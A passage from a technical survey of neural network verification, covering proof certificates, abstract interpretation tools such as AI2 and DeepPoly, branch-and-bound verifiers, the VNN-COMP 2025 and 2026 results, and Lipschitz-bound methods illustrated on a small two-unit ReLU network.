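The proof is a tree. Each branching point is a case split on one unit, and each leaf must contain a proof that its case is impossible. Isac and colleagues construct these leaf proofs using Farkas' lemma, a classical result. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, one can multiply the constraints by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction, such as 2.4 ≤ 2. The verifier only has to record these numbers.

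For the example network, let a be the output of the first unit and b that of the second, so that f = a − b. To prove that f can't exceed 2.4, a tree with three leaves is enough:

| Case | Calculation |
|---|---|
| First unit off | a = 0 and b ≥ 0, so f ≤ 0 |
| Both units on | f = −2x₂, and x₂ ≥ −1, so f ≤ 2 |
| First unit on, second off | f = x₁ − x₂ = (x₁ + x₂) − 2x₂ ≤ 0 + 2 = 2 |

In the last case, the multipliers are 1 for the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and 2 for the constraint −x₂ ≤ 1. A checker can confirm this using only multiplication and addition, without search or the simplex method. It also has to check that the tree covers every case.

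The first leaf covers two of the four activation patterns. The tree can be even smaller, because b is at least x₁ + x₂ whether the second unit is on or off. If the first unit is on, this bound gives f ≤ −2x₂ ≤ 2 without a second split. Proofs from real verifiers include similar intermediate facts, called lemmas, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about how to make such proofs smaller.

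On the ACAS Xu networks, producing proofs worked in almost all cases and increased the running time by 5.7% on average. Checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the original problem.

The checker can contain mistakes too. Marabou's first checker was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers, so it raised some of the same doubts as the verifier. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) proposed a checker with unlimited precision. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes the resulting checker, written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The checker's developers used Imandra to prove properties of the checker, including the version of Farkas' lemma it relies on.

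A sound checker with exact arithmetic can't accept a proof that the network with the hidden backdoor is robust, because the backdoor also works in exact arithmetic, so the claim is false. It could accept a proof that Murray's altered network is robust, because that claim is true in exact arithmetic and fails only when the network runs on a computer that rounds.

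## Proving claims about neural networks by abstract interpretation

Reluplex gives exact answers but often took hours on networks with a few hundred units. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) trades exactness for speed. It treats a network as a program and runs it on a set of inputs at once, layer by layer, much as FLUCTUAT runs numerical code. The resulting set contains every output the network can produce for those inputs, and usually some that it can't. If the same label has the highest score everywhere in that set, the network is robust on all those inputs.

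One example used to test AI2 starts with an image of a handwritten 8 that has 84 bright pixels. Each of these may become brighter by any amount, independently of the others. With 64-bit numbers, this allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images. AI2 proved in a single run that a convolutional network labels all of them as an 8.

### What AI2 took from program analysis

AI2 first rewrites the network as a program that uses only weighted sums and case distinctions. A ReLU unit becomes a case distinction between on and off. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of values, has one case for each value that could be the largest. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in an image, so it is a large weighted sum with many zeros and repeated weights.

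The sets are usually zonotopes, the shapes that FLUCTUAT describes with shared noise symbols. AI2 computes weighted sums of zonotopes exactly. At a case distinction, it cuts the zonotope in two, processes each piece, and merges the results. For example, if x = 1 + 2s and the noise symbol s lies between −1 and 1, the case x ≥ 0 keeps only s ≥ −0.5. With several noise symbols, a cut piece is usually not a zonotope, so AI2 replaces it with a slightly larger zonotope. Merging adds further points that the network can't reach, but it keeps the number of sets from doubling at every unit. The user can also let AI2 keep up to a chosen number of pieces separate, which is slower but more precise.

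Much of this came directly from work on programs. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot published the zonotope analysis in 2009 and a way to cut zonotopes in 2010, both for numerical code. AI2 used zonotopes through Apron, a general library for program analysers. Chaudhuri, who co-wrote the AI2 paper, had also co-written the papers on continuity and slopes. The AI2 paper cites those papers, the 2009 analysis of path pairs and the 2013 work on unstable tests, while the Reluplex paper mentions none of them.

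Gehr and colleagues observe that neural networks can be far larger than the programs in that earlier work but lack their loops and arrays. AI2 therefore has no rules for loops. It also doesn't need to check whether the output jumps at branch boundaries, because it covers both sides of every branch and compares the resulting scores directly.

### Faster proofs on larger networks

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with six limits on how much the bright pixels could change, which gave 60 claims for each network. On an MNIST network with 1,200 units, AI2 proved 57 claims using up to 64 zonotopes at a time, while Reluplex proved three within its limit of one hour per claim. On a network with 1,800 units, AI2 proved 45 claims and Reluplex proved none, though Reluplex refuted some, which AI2 can't do. On networks with up to 600 units, the two tools proved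 roughly the same claims.

The choice of shape had a large effect. On the 1,800-unit network, intervals proved 11 of the 60 claims and single zonotopes proved 43. Allowing 64 zonotopes added only two more. General polyhedra are more precise than zonotopes, but they took several days on even the smallest networks. AI2 could also handle convolutional networks, which Reluplex did not support at the time. The largest had 53,000 units. AI2 needed at most a minute and a half per claim for the MNIST convolutional network and an hour for the CIFAR-10 one.

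Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare ways of training networks to resist attacks. For each of 20 images, they calculated the direction in which a standard attack would change the pixels, then measured the largest change in that direction for which AI2 could prove that the label stayed the same. The average was 0.026 for an ordinary network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two defences, and 0.209 for a third, which trains the network on the results of a stronger, repeated attack. Each proof covers changes in only one direction, so it rules out that attack but not changes in other directions.

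### Four bounds for the small network

Cutting and merging at every unit is slow and loses precision. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues replaced this step with approximations designed for neural networks. Their 2018 tool, DeepZ, also accounts for rounding in floating-point arithmetic.

The example network, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), shows how much the approximation matters. The claim is again that f is at most 2.4 for x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1, where its exact maximum is 2. The first unit outputs a and the second outputs b. The input z of each unit lies between −1 and 3.

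With intervals, a and b each lie between 0 and 3, so f = a − b is at most 3.

For zonotopes, write x₁ = 1 + s₁ and x₂ = s₂. The inputs of the two units are then 1 + s₁ − s₂ and 1 + s₁ + s₂. The standard approximation encloses ReLU in a band around a straight line. For z between −1 and 3, ReLU(z) is never more than 0.375 away from 0.75z + 0.375, so each unit gets a new noise symbol for the difference:

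a = 0.75(1 + s₁ − s₂) + 0.375 + 0.375s₃
b = 0.75(1 + s₁ + s₂) + 0.375 + 0.375s₄

Subtracting gives f = −1.5s₂ + 0.375s₃ − 0.375s₄, which is at most 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 2.25. FLUCTUAT approximates squares in the same way.

DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) presented in *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks*, gives each unit a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound. CROWN, which another group published in 2018, is very similar. The upper bound is the line that meets ReLU at both ends of the range, here 0.75z + 0.75. The lower bound is αz, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. To bound f from above, the method uses the upper bound for a, which has a plus sign, and the lower bound for b, which has a minus sign:

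f ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.75 − α(x₁ + x₂).

By default, DeepPoly sets α to 1 if the unit's range extends further above 0 than below it, as it does here. The right side is then 0.75 − 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂, which is at most 2.5. In general, this upper bound is 3 − α for α up to 0.75 and 1.5 + α for larger α, so it is smallest at α = 0.75, where it equals 2.25. This matches the zonotope result because the lower edge of the zonotope's band also has a slope of 0.75.

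| Method | Upper bound on f | Proves f ≤ 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 3 | no |
| Linear bounds, default slope | 2.5 | no |
| Linear bounds, best slope | 2.25 | yes |
| Zonotopes | 2.25 | yes |

Intervals lose the most precision because they don't capture that both units depend on the same inputs. The output a reaches 3 only at input (2, −1), where b is 1, but the interval calculation combines a = 3 with b = 0.

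The linear bound with the default slope keeps this connection but is loose at (0, −1), where it reaches 2.5. The second unit's input at that point is −1, so the lower bound on b is also −1, even though a ReLU's output is never negative.

Zonotopes still overestimate by 0.25 because they treat the errors of the two units as independent. To reach 2.25, x₂ must be −1, a must lie on the upper edge of its band, and b must lie on the lower edge of its band. But when x₂ = −1, a is on its upper edge only at x₁ = 2 and b is on its lower edge only at x₁ = 1, so no input reaches 2.25. Such errors also accumulate in a deep network, because a loose bound in one layer widens the ranges of the units in the next, which widens their bands.

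### Splitting the problem when the bounds are too loose

f is at most 2.1, but none of these bounds could prove it. Branch and bound divides such a claim into cases and computes a separate bound for each. If the bound for a case is still too loose, the method divides that case again.

Suppose it splits on whether the first unit is on. If the unit is off, a is 0 and f is at most 0. If it is on, a is exactly x₁ − x₂, and with α = 1 for the second unit,

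f ≤ (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂ ≤ 2.

A single split therefore gives the exact maximum. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding errors, because splitting on every unit would leave cases with only one activation pattern each, and the network is linear in each case. Reluplex also splits on units, but it uses the simplex method in each case, while bound propagation needs only a few passes through the network.

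The quick method can give a worse bound after a split because it ignores the condition that the split places on the inputs. Suppose we split on the second unit first. When this unit is off, b is 0 and the linear bound is f ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.75. Over the whole square of inputs, this reaches 3, which is worse than before the split. The maximum is at (2, −1), which is outside this case because the second unit is off only when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

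A linear programming solver would take the condition into account but would be slow. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, instead add the condition to the bound with a multiplier β:

f ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.75 − β(x₁ + x₂), where β ≥ 0.

In this case x₁ + x₂ is never positive, so the new term is never negative and the bound remains valid. With β = 0.75, the bound falls from 3 to 2.25. The same method improves the range of the first unit. Its input x₁ − x₂ is at least (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁, which is never negative, so the first unit is always on when the second is off. Then a is exactly x₁ − x₂, and β = 1 gives f ≤ −2x₂ ≤ 2.

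When the second unit is on, the best linear bound is still 2.25, so a proof of f ≤ 2.1 needs another split in that case. Starting with the first unit took only one split. On a network with thousands of units, the order of splits can determine whether the proof finishes.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, is named after these slopes and multipliers. It improves both by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting each number to tighten the bound, and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. Wang and colleagues report that their method is up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

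Branch and bound can split the inputs instead of the units. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. An image has thousands of inputs, and halving the range of one pixel usually changes little, so verifiers of image networks more often split the units.

### Charon

Chaudhuri also co-wrote a verifier that splits inputs. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, combined abstract interpretation with a search for counterexamples in a tool called Charon. For a given region of inputs and a label, Charon does the following:

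1. It searches the region for the input with the smallest margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. If the margin is zero or negative, the input is a counterexample.
2. Otherwise, it chooses between intervals and zonotopes, decides how many pieces to keep separate, and tries to prove the claim.
3. If the proof fails, it cuts the region in two and starts again on each part.

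In one example, both inputs of a small network range from 0.3 to 0.7. Charon can't prove the claim for this whole square with a single zonotope, so it cuts the square at x₁ = 0.5 and proves the claim for the left half with zonotopes. It then cuts the right half at x₂ = 0.42 and uses intervals for the lower part and zonotopes for the upper part to complete the proof.

Charon makes these choices with a rule trained on only 12 claims about ACAS Xu. Training tested different settings for the rule and kept those that solved the most claims in the least time. The rule uses a few facts about each problem, including the size of the region and the smallest margin found. The soundness of a proof doesn't depend on the rule, since a bad choice can only waste time.

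The search in the first step may miss a counterexample however small the region becomes, so Charon could keep splitting forever. Anderson and colleagues therefore make it stop as soon as the search finds an input whose margin is at most a tiny number δ. (This δ limits a difference in scores, not the size of a perturbation.) That input may be a false alarm, but its label is then close to changing. To prove that this version always terminates, they assume that the computed set of outputs shrinks at least in proportion to the region of inputs, which extends the K-Lipschitz property from the network to the analysis. Once a region is small enough, all its margins are close together, so either one of them is at most δ or Charon proves the region robust.

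Of 585 claims about fully connected networks, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, another tool that splits inputs, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. Charon's search for counterexamples was a major reason. Charon refuted 123 claims, while Reluplex refuted one and ReluVal none. When a convolutional network was included, Charon solved about 60% more claims than AI2 with 64 zonotopes, although Anderson and colleagues had to write their own version of AI2 because they had no access to the original.

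Charon shares an author with the 2010 and 2011 papers but cites neither. Its main ideas came from AI2 and from research on adversarial examples.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Since 2020, the annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on the same claims, with a time limit for each claim and hardware of equal cost. Verifiers earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year and α,β-CROWN won. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and reports that α,β-CROWN won again.

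In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The following table shows some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
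| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Neural network verification has become much faster since 2017, when Reluplex often needed hours to prove one claim about one ACAS Xu network. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

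The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about it. Some claims about VGG16 let only one pixel change, so most units have very narrow ranges. The traffic sign networks are much smaller, but no tool proved any claim about them. Their units output only −1 or 1, with a jump at 0 that ReLU units don't have.

The 94% figure depends on which problems were selected. Sentence classifiers account for almost a third of them, and without those the figure is 91%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then calculates linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems chosen to cover a range of difficulty, including many that it had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

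The image classifiers in those 60 problems were trained in a way that made them easier to verify but less accurate. One classifier labels 57.19% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while ordinary networks label well over 90% correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that 35.49% of the images are labeled correctly and stay so when each pixel changes by up to 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. For a similar network with a limit of 2/255, 83.54% of images are labeled correctly and 66.04% could be proved both correct and robust.

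Vibecheck, which placed second, solved 3,108 problems without a recorded wrong answer. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Several mature tools from the previous year's competition were available to learn from, but the result is still strong evidence that a language model can now build a competitive verifier.

### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, either a false proof or a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, which its developer blames partly on a late bug in how it printed counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN one.

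A low error count is weak evidence that a tool is sound, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs and reports a proof if none of the values it finds breaks the claim. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound, yet SobolBox had 204 accepted proofs and only two wrong answers.

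Two sets of problems test soundness more directly. The first consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, encoded as networks using a construction inspired by the proof that verification is NP-complete. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on this set, and CORA gave one. The second, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on this set.

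Rounding complicates the judging too. To check a counterexample, the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required value by at most 0.0001, they don't penalise the tool, but they also don't use that counterexample to reject another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that inputs very close to the limit may give different results on other systems. Their long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that others can check, as Marabou already does.

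### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, then apply exponentials and a division. Each of these operations needs its own approximation, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them further to make verification possible. They label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each pixel could change by only 1/255, yet α,β-CROWN proved just 123 of the 200 claims. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but this result is doubtful. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, and the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably have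 done as well.

Of the networks in the competition, the sentence classifiers come closest to language models. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small ReLU network then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and took the smallest box containing the resulting lists of numbers. The verifier has to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

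α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these problems, but 61% of the claims were false. A proof also says nothing about a rewording that falls outside the box, and the language model that produces the numbers is not part of the verified network. The team behind NeuralSAT has proposed an abstract domain for GPT models called ZonoGPT, but none of the scored problems in 2026 concerned a network that generates text. Current language models have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG16, and proofs of robustness for a whole model of that size remain out of reach.

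Randomised smoothing is a statistical alternative for networks too large for these methods. It builds a new classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, and the classifier's robustness guarantee holds with high probability.

### Small perturbations and realistic ones

Most proofs about image networks cover a norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance of one image. A common objection is that these balls have little to do with the image changes that occur in use. If a camera moves slightly to one side, an edge in the picture shifts by a few pixels, and some of those pixels may go from black to white. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the L-infinity distance between the two pictures is then as large as it can be, so a ball of radius 1/255 around the first picture does not contain the second.

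Norm balls fit some situations, such as when an attacker can change individual pixels or a sensor has a known maximum error. For ACAS Xu, the inputs are physical quantities such as distances and speeds, so a range of inputs corresponds to a set of real encounters. A network whose label changes when pixels change by at most 1/255 is fragile, however well it handles other changes. But passing that test is no evidence that it can handle a new camera angle or bad weather.

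Verifiers can also work with other sets of inputs. In AI2's brightening claims, bright pixels can change while dark ones stay fixed. Gehr and colleagues point out that rotating or shifting an image involves only one or two numbers, so a few zonotopes can closely cover the possible results.

Another approach puts a second network in front of the classifier. The developers of Marabou trained a network to slant handwritten digits by varying amounts and connected its output to a digit classifier. The verifier checks a ball of settings for the slanting network, where a small change in the settings can alter many pixels. In 2026, six tools solved all 72 of these problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other eight. The proofs cover only images that the slanting network can generate, so how well they apply to real slanted handwriting depends on how well the network imitates it.

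A third group of problems starts from a detailed 3D scan of indoor rooms. Its designers calculated how much each pixel can change when a camera moves, then let every pixel vary independently within its range. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by only about 0.00025 degrees. Larger movements would widen the pixel ranges and include more pictures that no camera position could produce, which would make a proof harder to find and a counterexample less meaningful.

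## Lipschitz bounds for neural networks

The verifiers in the last two sections examine the neighbourhood of one input at a time. A Lipschitz constant holds for every pair of inputs, so the same constant can help certify any image a network receives. The 2011 method for programs, which proves continuity and bounds the slope of each path, also applies to ReLU networks. The two branches of a ReLU unit agree at 0, so the network is always continuous and only its slopes need bounding.

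### Slopes of the small network

For a weighted sum, the entries of the robustness matrix are the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The rule for branches keeps the larger slope, so the unit leaves the entries unchanged. The entries of a layer's matrix are therefore the absolute values of its weights.

In the example network, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the absolute values of the first layer's weights form a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and those of the output weights form the matrix (1, 1). Multiplying the output matrix by the first layer's gives (2, 2), so if each input changes by at most 1, the output changes by at most 2 + 2 = 4. Since f(1, 0) = 0, this proves that f ≤ 4 when each input is within 1 of its value at (1, 0). Sensitivity types gave the same bound, which is too weak to prove the claim that f ≤ 2.4.

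The actual slopes are smaller:

| First unit | Second unit | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ | Sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| on | off | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| off | on | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the L-infinity distance, both inputs can move by the full amount, so the absolute values of the two slopes add up. The largest sum over the linear pieces is 2, which is the true Lipschitz constant. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the steepest linear piece always gives the constant. The proof follows a straight line from one input to the other, as the argument for the 2011 theorem does. A constant of 2 proves the claim by showing that f can't exceed 2 on the square, and 2 is also the exact maximum of f there.

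Like the sensitivity types, the matrix product does not account for cancellation between the two units. The slope in x₁ never reaches 2, because the units' effects cancel when both are on, and only one unit has an effect when the other is off. In a deep network these overestimates multiply, so a factor of 2 in each of ten layers makes the bound 1,024 times too large.

Keeping the signs of the slopes recovers some of the lost precision. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues compute a range for every slope, and they cite the 2011 paper as one of their inspirations. In the example, the first unit's slope lies between 0 and 1 in x₁ and between −1 and 0 in x₂. Both of the second unit's slopes lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second unit's ranges from the first's gives −1 to 1 for x₁ and −2 to 0 for x₂, so the output moves by at most 1 +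 2 = 3. This bound is still too high because the two extreme slopes occur in different activation patterns.

Much of the work on neural networks instead uses the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A layer's constant is then its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. Multiplying the norms of all layers gives a constant for the network. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, trace this bound to the paper by Szegedy and colleagues that reported adversarial examples. In the small network, each layer stretches vectors by at most √2, so the product is 2, which is the exact Euclidean constant because f equals −2x₂ when both units are on. But the corners of the square are √2 away from (1, 0), so the bound it gives on the square is only f ≤ 2.83.

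| Method | Upper bound on f | Proves f ≤ 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of robustness matrices | 4 | no |
| Ranges of slopes | 3 | no |
| Product of spectral norms | 2.83 | no |
| Exact constant in the L-infinity distance | 2 | yes |

### Linking the changes in several units

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) presented LipSDP, a method that gives tighter bounds. One can follow it by hand on the absolute value function, written as the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The product of the weight matrices' norms is 2 for this network, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

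Take two inputs that differ by d, and let r and s be the resulting changes in the outputs of the first and second unit. The output of a ReLU unit moves in the same direction as its input, and never further. Therefore

r(d − r) ≥ 0 and s(−d − s) ≥ 0.

Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

d² − (r + s)² = 2r(d − r) + 2s(−d − s) + (d − r + s)².

No term on the right can be negative, so (r + s)² is at most d². The output never changes by more than the input does, and the constant is 1.

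LipSDP automates the search for such an identity. It looks for the smallest number ρ, and for multipliers such as the two 2s above, that prove that the squared output change is at most ρ times the squared input change. The Lipschitz constant is then at most √ρ. This optimisation problem is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can handle. For a network with n units, the user can choose how many multipliers to use, from one per layer, which is the fastest option, to about n² in total.

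The version with n² multipliers is unsound. For each pair of units, it adds the constraint that the gap between their outputs can't change by more than the gap between their inputs. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is a counterexample. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises both units' inputs by 1, but only the first unit's output rises. With the false constraint, LipSDP accepts any positive Lipschitz constant for this network, although the network's output rises from 0 to 1. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that this version's bounds almost coincided with a lower bound on the true constant, but because of the mistake, the bounds may not be upper bounds. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, still includes the false lemma in its presentation of LipSDP. Using one multiplier per unit, as in the absolute value example, avoids the problem.

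LipSDP is slow on large networks because its main constraint involves every unit at once. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits this constraint into an equivalent collection of smaller ones, which helps most in deep networks. But according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP are still much less scalable than multiplying norms.

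### Hardness results and their assumptions

An exact method can check every linear piece of a network and pick the steepest. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n units each, the number of pieces can grow roughly as n^(hd). For five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, the limit is about 10⁵¹ pieces.

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing a network's exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so no exact method can be fast on every network unless P = NP. Froese and colleagues extend this to other distances, including L-infinity. With two hidden layers, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard, because it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output. If the output is never positive, passing it through one more ReLU gives a network that always returns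 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. An approximation within any fixed factor would distinguish these two cases.

*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the Lipschitz constant within a factor below 22/21, even for deep networks with a single input. The proof uses ReLU(2x) − 2ReLU(2x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the function's output back into it doubles the number of linear pieces each time, so a network with one input can have exponentially many.

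Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing all the pieces is essentially optimal, because no algorithm can have an exponent that grows much more slowly than the number of inputs. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the logic problem used in the hardness proof for Reluplex, takes exponential time in the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a faster algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Among the results that depended on the hypothesis, Fortnow lists a lower bound for finding cliques, groups of mutually connected points in a network. Froese and colleagues start from a version of the clique problem, so their claim of optimality is no longer supported. The refutation does not by itself provide a faster way to compute Lipschitz constants.

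The NP-hardness results still hold, because the new 3-SAT algorithm takes far more than polynomial time. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to rule out even approximations that are off by a factor almost as large as the size of the network's description. Froese and colleagues state the same result as NP-hardness, and it survives only in that form.

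They also prove W[1]-hardness, which means that an algorithm for Lipschitz constants would yield similar algorithms for many other problems, including clique, if its running time were a polynomial in the network's size, with a fixed exponent, times any function of the number of inputs. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that no such algorithm exists. Without that hypothesis, its nonexistence is a separate conjecture.

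### From a margin to a safe distance

Suppose a classifier's highest score exceeds the next highest by a margin m, and each score is K-Lipschitz. If the input changes by δ, the top score falls by at most Kδ and any rival rises by at most Kδ. The label can't change as long as 2Kδ is less than m, so every input closer than

m / (2K)

gets the same label.

Bounding the difference between two scores directly can give a larger radius, because the top score may not fall fastest where a rival rises fastest. If the whole list of scores is L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean distance, the difference between any two of them changes by at most √2 · L times the change in the input. The radius is then m / (√2 · L). This is a special case of a theorem that Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) state for many distances in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

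Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the small network's output f exceeds 2.4. At (1, 0), f is 0, so the margin is 2.4. The exact constant of 2 gives a radius of 2.4/2 = 1.2, twice the 0.6 that the matrix product gives. The radius of 1.2 can't be improved, because f reaches 2.4 at (1.2, −1.2), which is 1.2 away in the L-infinity distance.

Once the Lipschitz constant is known, certifying an input takes almost no computation beyond running the network. The certificate shows only that the label is stable. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both correctly labelled and certified at a given radius.

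### Labels with an option to abstain

No classifier that uses more than one label can be robust everywhere. Leino and colleagues make a global form of robustness possible by letting the network abstain. Their definition requires any two inputs within δ of each other to get the same label, unless the network abstains on at least one of them.

To build such a network, they add an extra score. Let j be the label with the highest score yⱼ, and let Kᵢ be a Lipschitz constant for the score yᵢ. The score for abstaining is the largest value of

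yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · δ/2

over all other labels i. If this is higher than yⱼ, some rival might overtake the top label within a distance of δ/2, and the network abstains. Whenever it does give a label, the margin argument guarantees that the original network gives the same label to every input within δ/2.

Suppose two inputs within δ of each other received different labels. The point halfway between them is within δ/2 of both, so the original network would have to give it both labels, which is impossible. The guarantee therefore holds for all pairs of inputs, including untested ones. With δ = 1, a classifier that labels numbers positive or negative abstains between −0.5 and 0.5.

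A network that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so a network's usefulness depends on how often it gives an answer on real data. The extra score works as a check at run time, so the user receives a label only if it comes with a certificate.

### Training for a small constant

Ordinary training produces networks with very large Lipschitz bounds. Leino and colleagues found that the product of norms was more than ten million for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, far too large to certify anything. Training has to increase the margins relative to the bound, because dividing all the scores by a constant shrinks both by the same factor.

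Leino and colleagues do this by treating an abstention as a wrong answer during training. Training then penalises the network if it mislabels an image or can't certify its answer, which discourages unnecessary steepness. For their CIFAR-10 network, the product of norms gave a bound of 15.8. A search for the steepest change found a slope of 11.0, so the bound was at most 44% too high.

Leino and colleagues proved that relying on a global Lipschitz constant need not limit certification. Some researchers had expected a global constant to be too crude, since a network can be steep far from real images and gentle near them. If a network's local constants certify a finite set of points at radius δ, points with different labels must be more than 2δ apart. Another classifier can then place its boundary halfway between neighbouring points with different labels and use the distance to that boundary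 as its score. This score is 1-Lipschitz everywhere, and all the original points are more than δ from the boundary, so the global constant certifies them too. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier, or that the classifier will label new images correctly.

Their network had a certified accuracy of 58.4% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, compared with 51.3% for the best earlier deterministic method. Certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds. Randomised smoothing, whose guarantee is only probabilistic, reached 64.2% but took more than ten hours.

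### Layers that cannot amplify

Another approach is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that the whole network is too. This is usually done with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. The small network's first layer rotates vectors by 45 degrees and stretches them by √2, so dividing its weights by √2 makes it orthogonal. A product of norms is often far too high because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most. Orthogonal layers avoid this error because they stretch all directions equally.

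ReLU is 1-Lipschitz as well, but it erases all differences between negative inputs. Leino and colleagues got better results with MinMax, which sorts two numbers. Reed and Pierce used essentially the same function, which they called cswp, to give insertion sort a type. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) take the absolute value of some of the numbers in each layer and leave the others unchanged. They show that MinMax amounts to rotating the input, applying this operation and rotating back.

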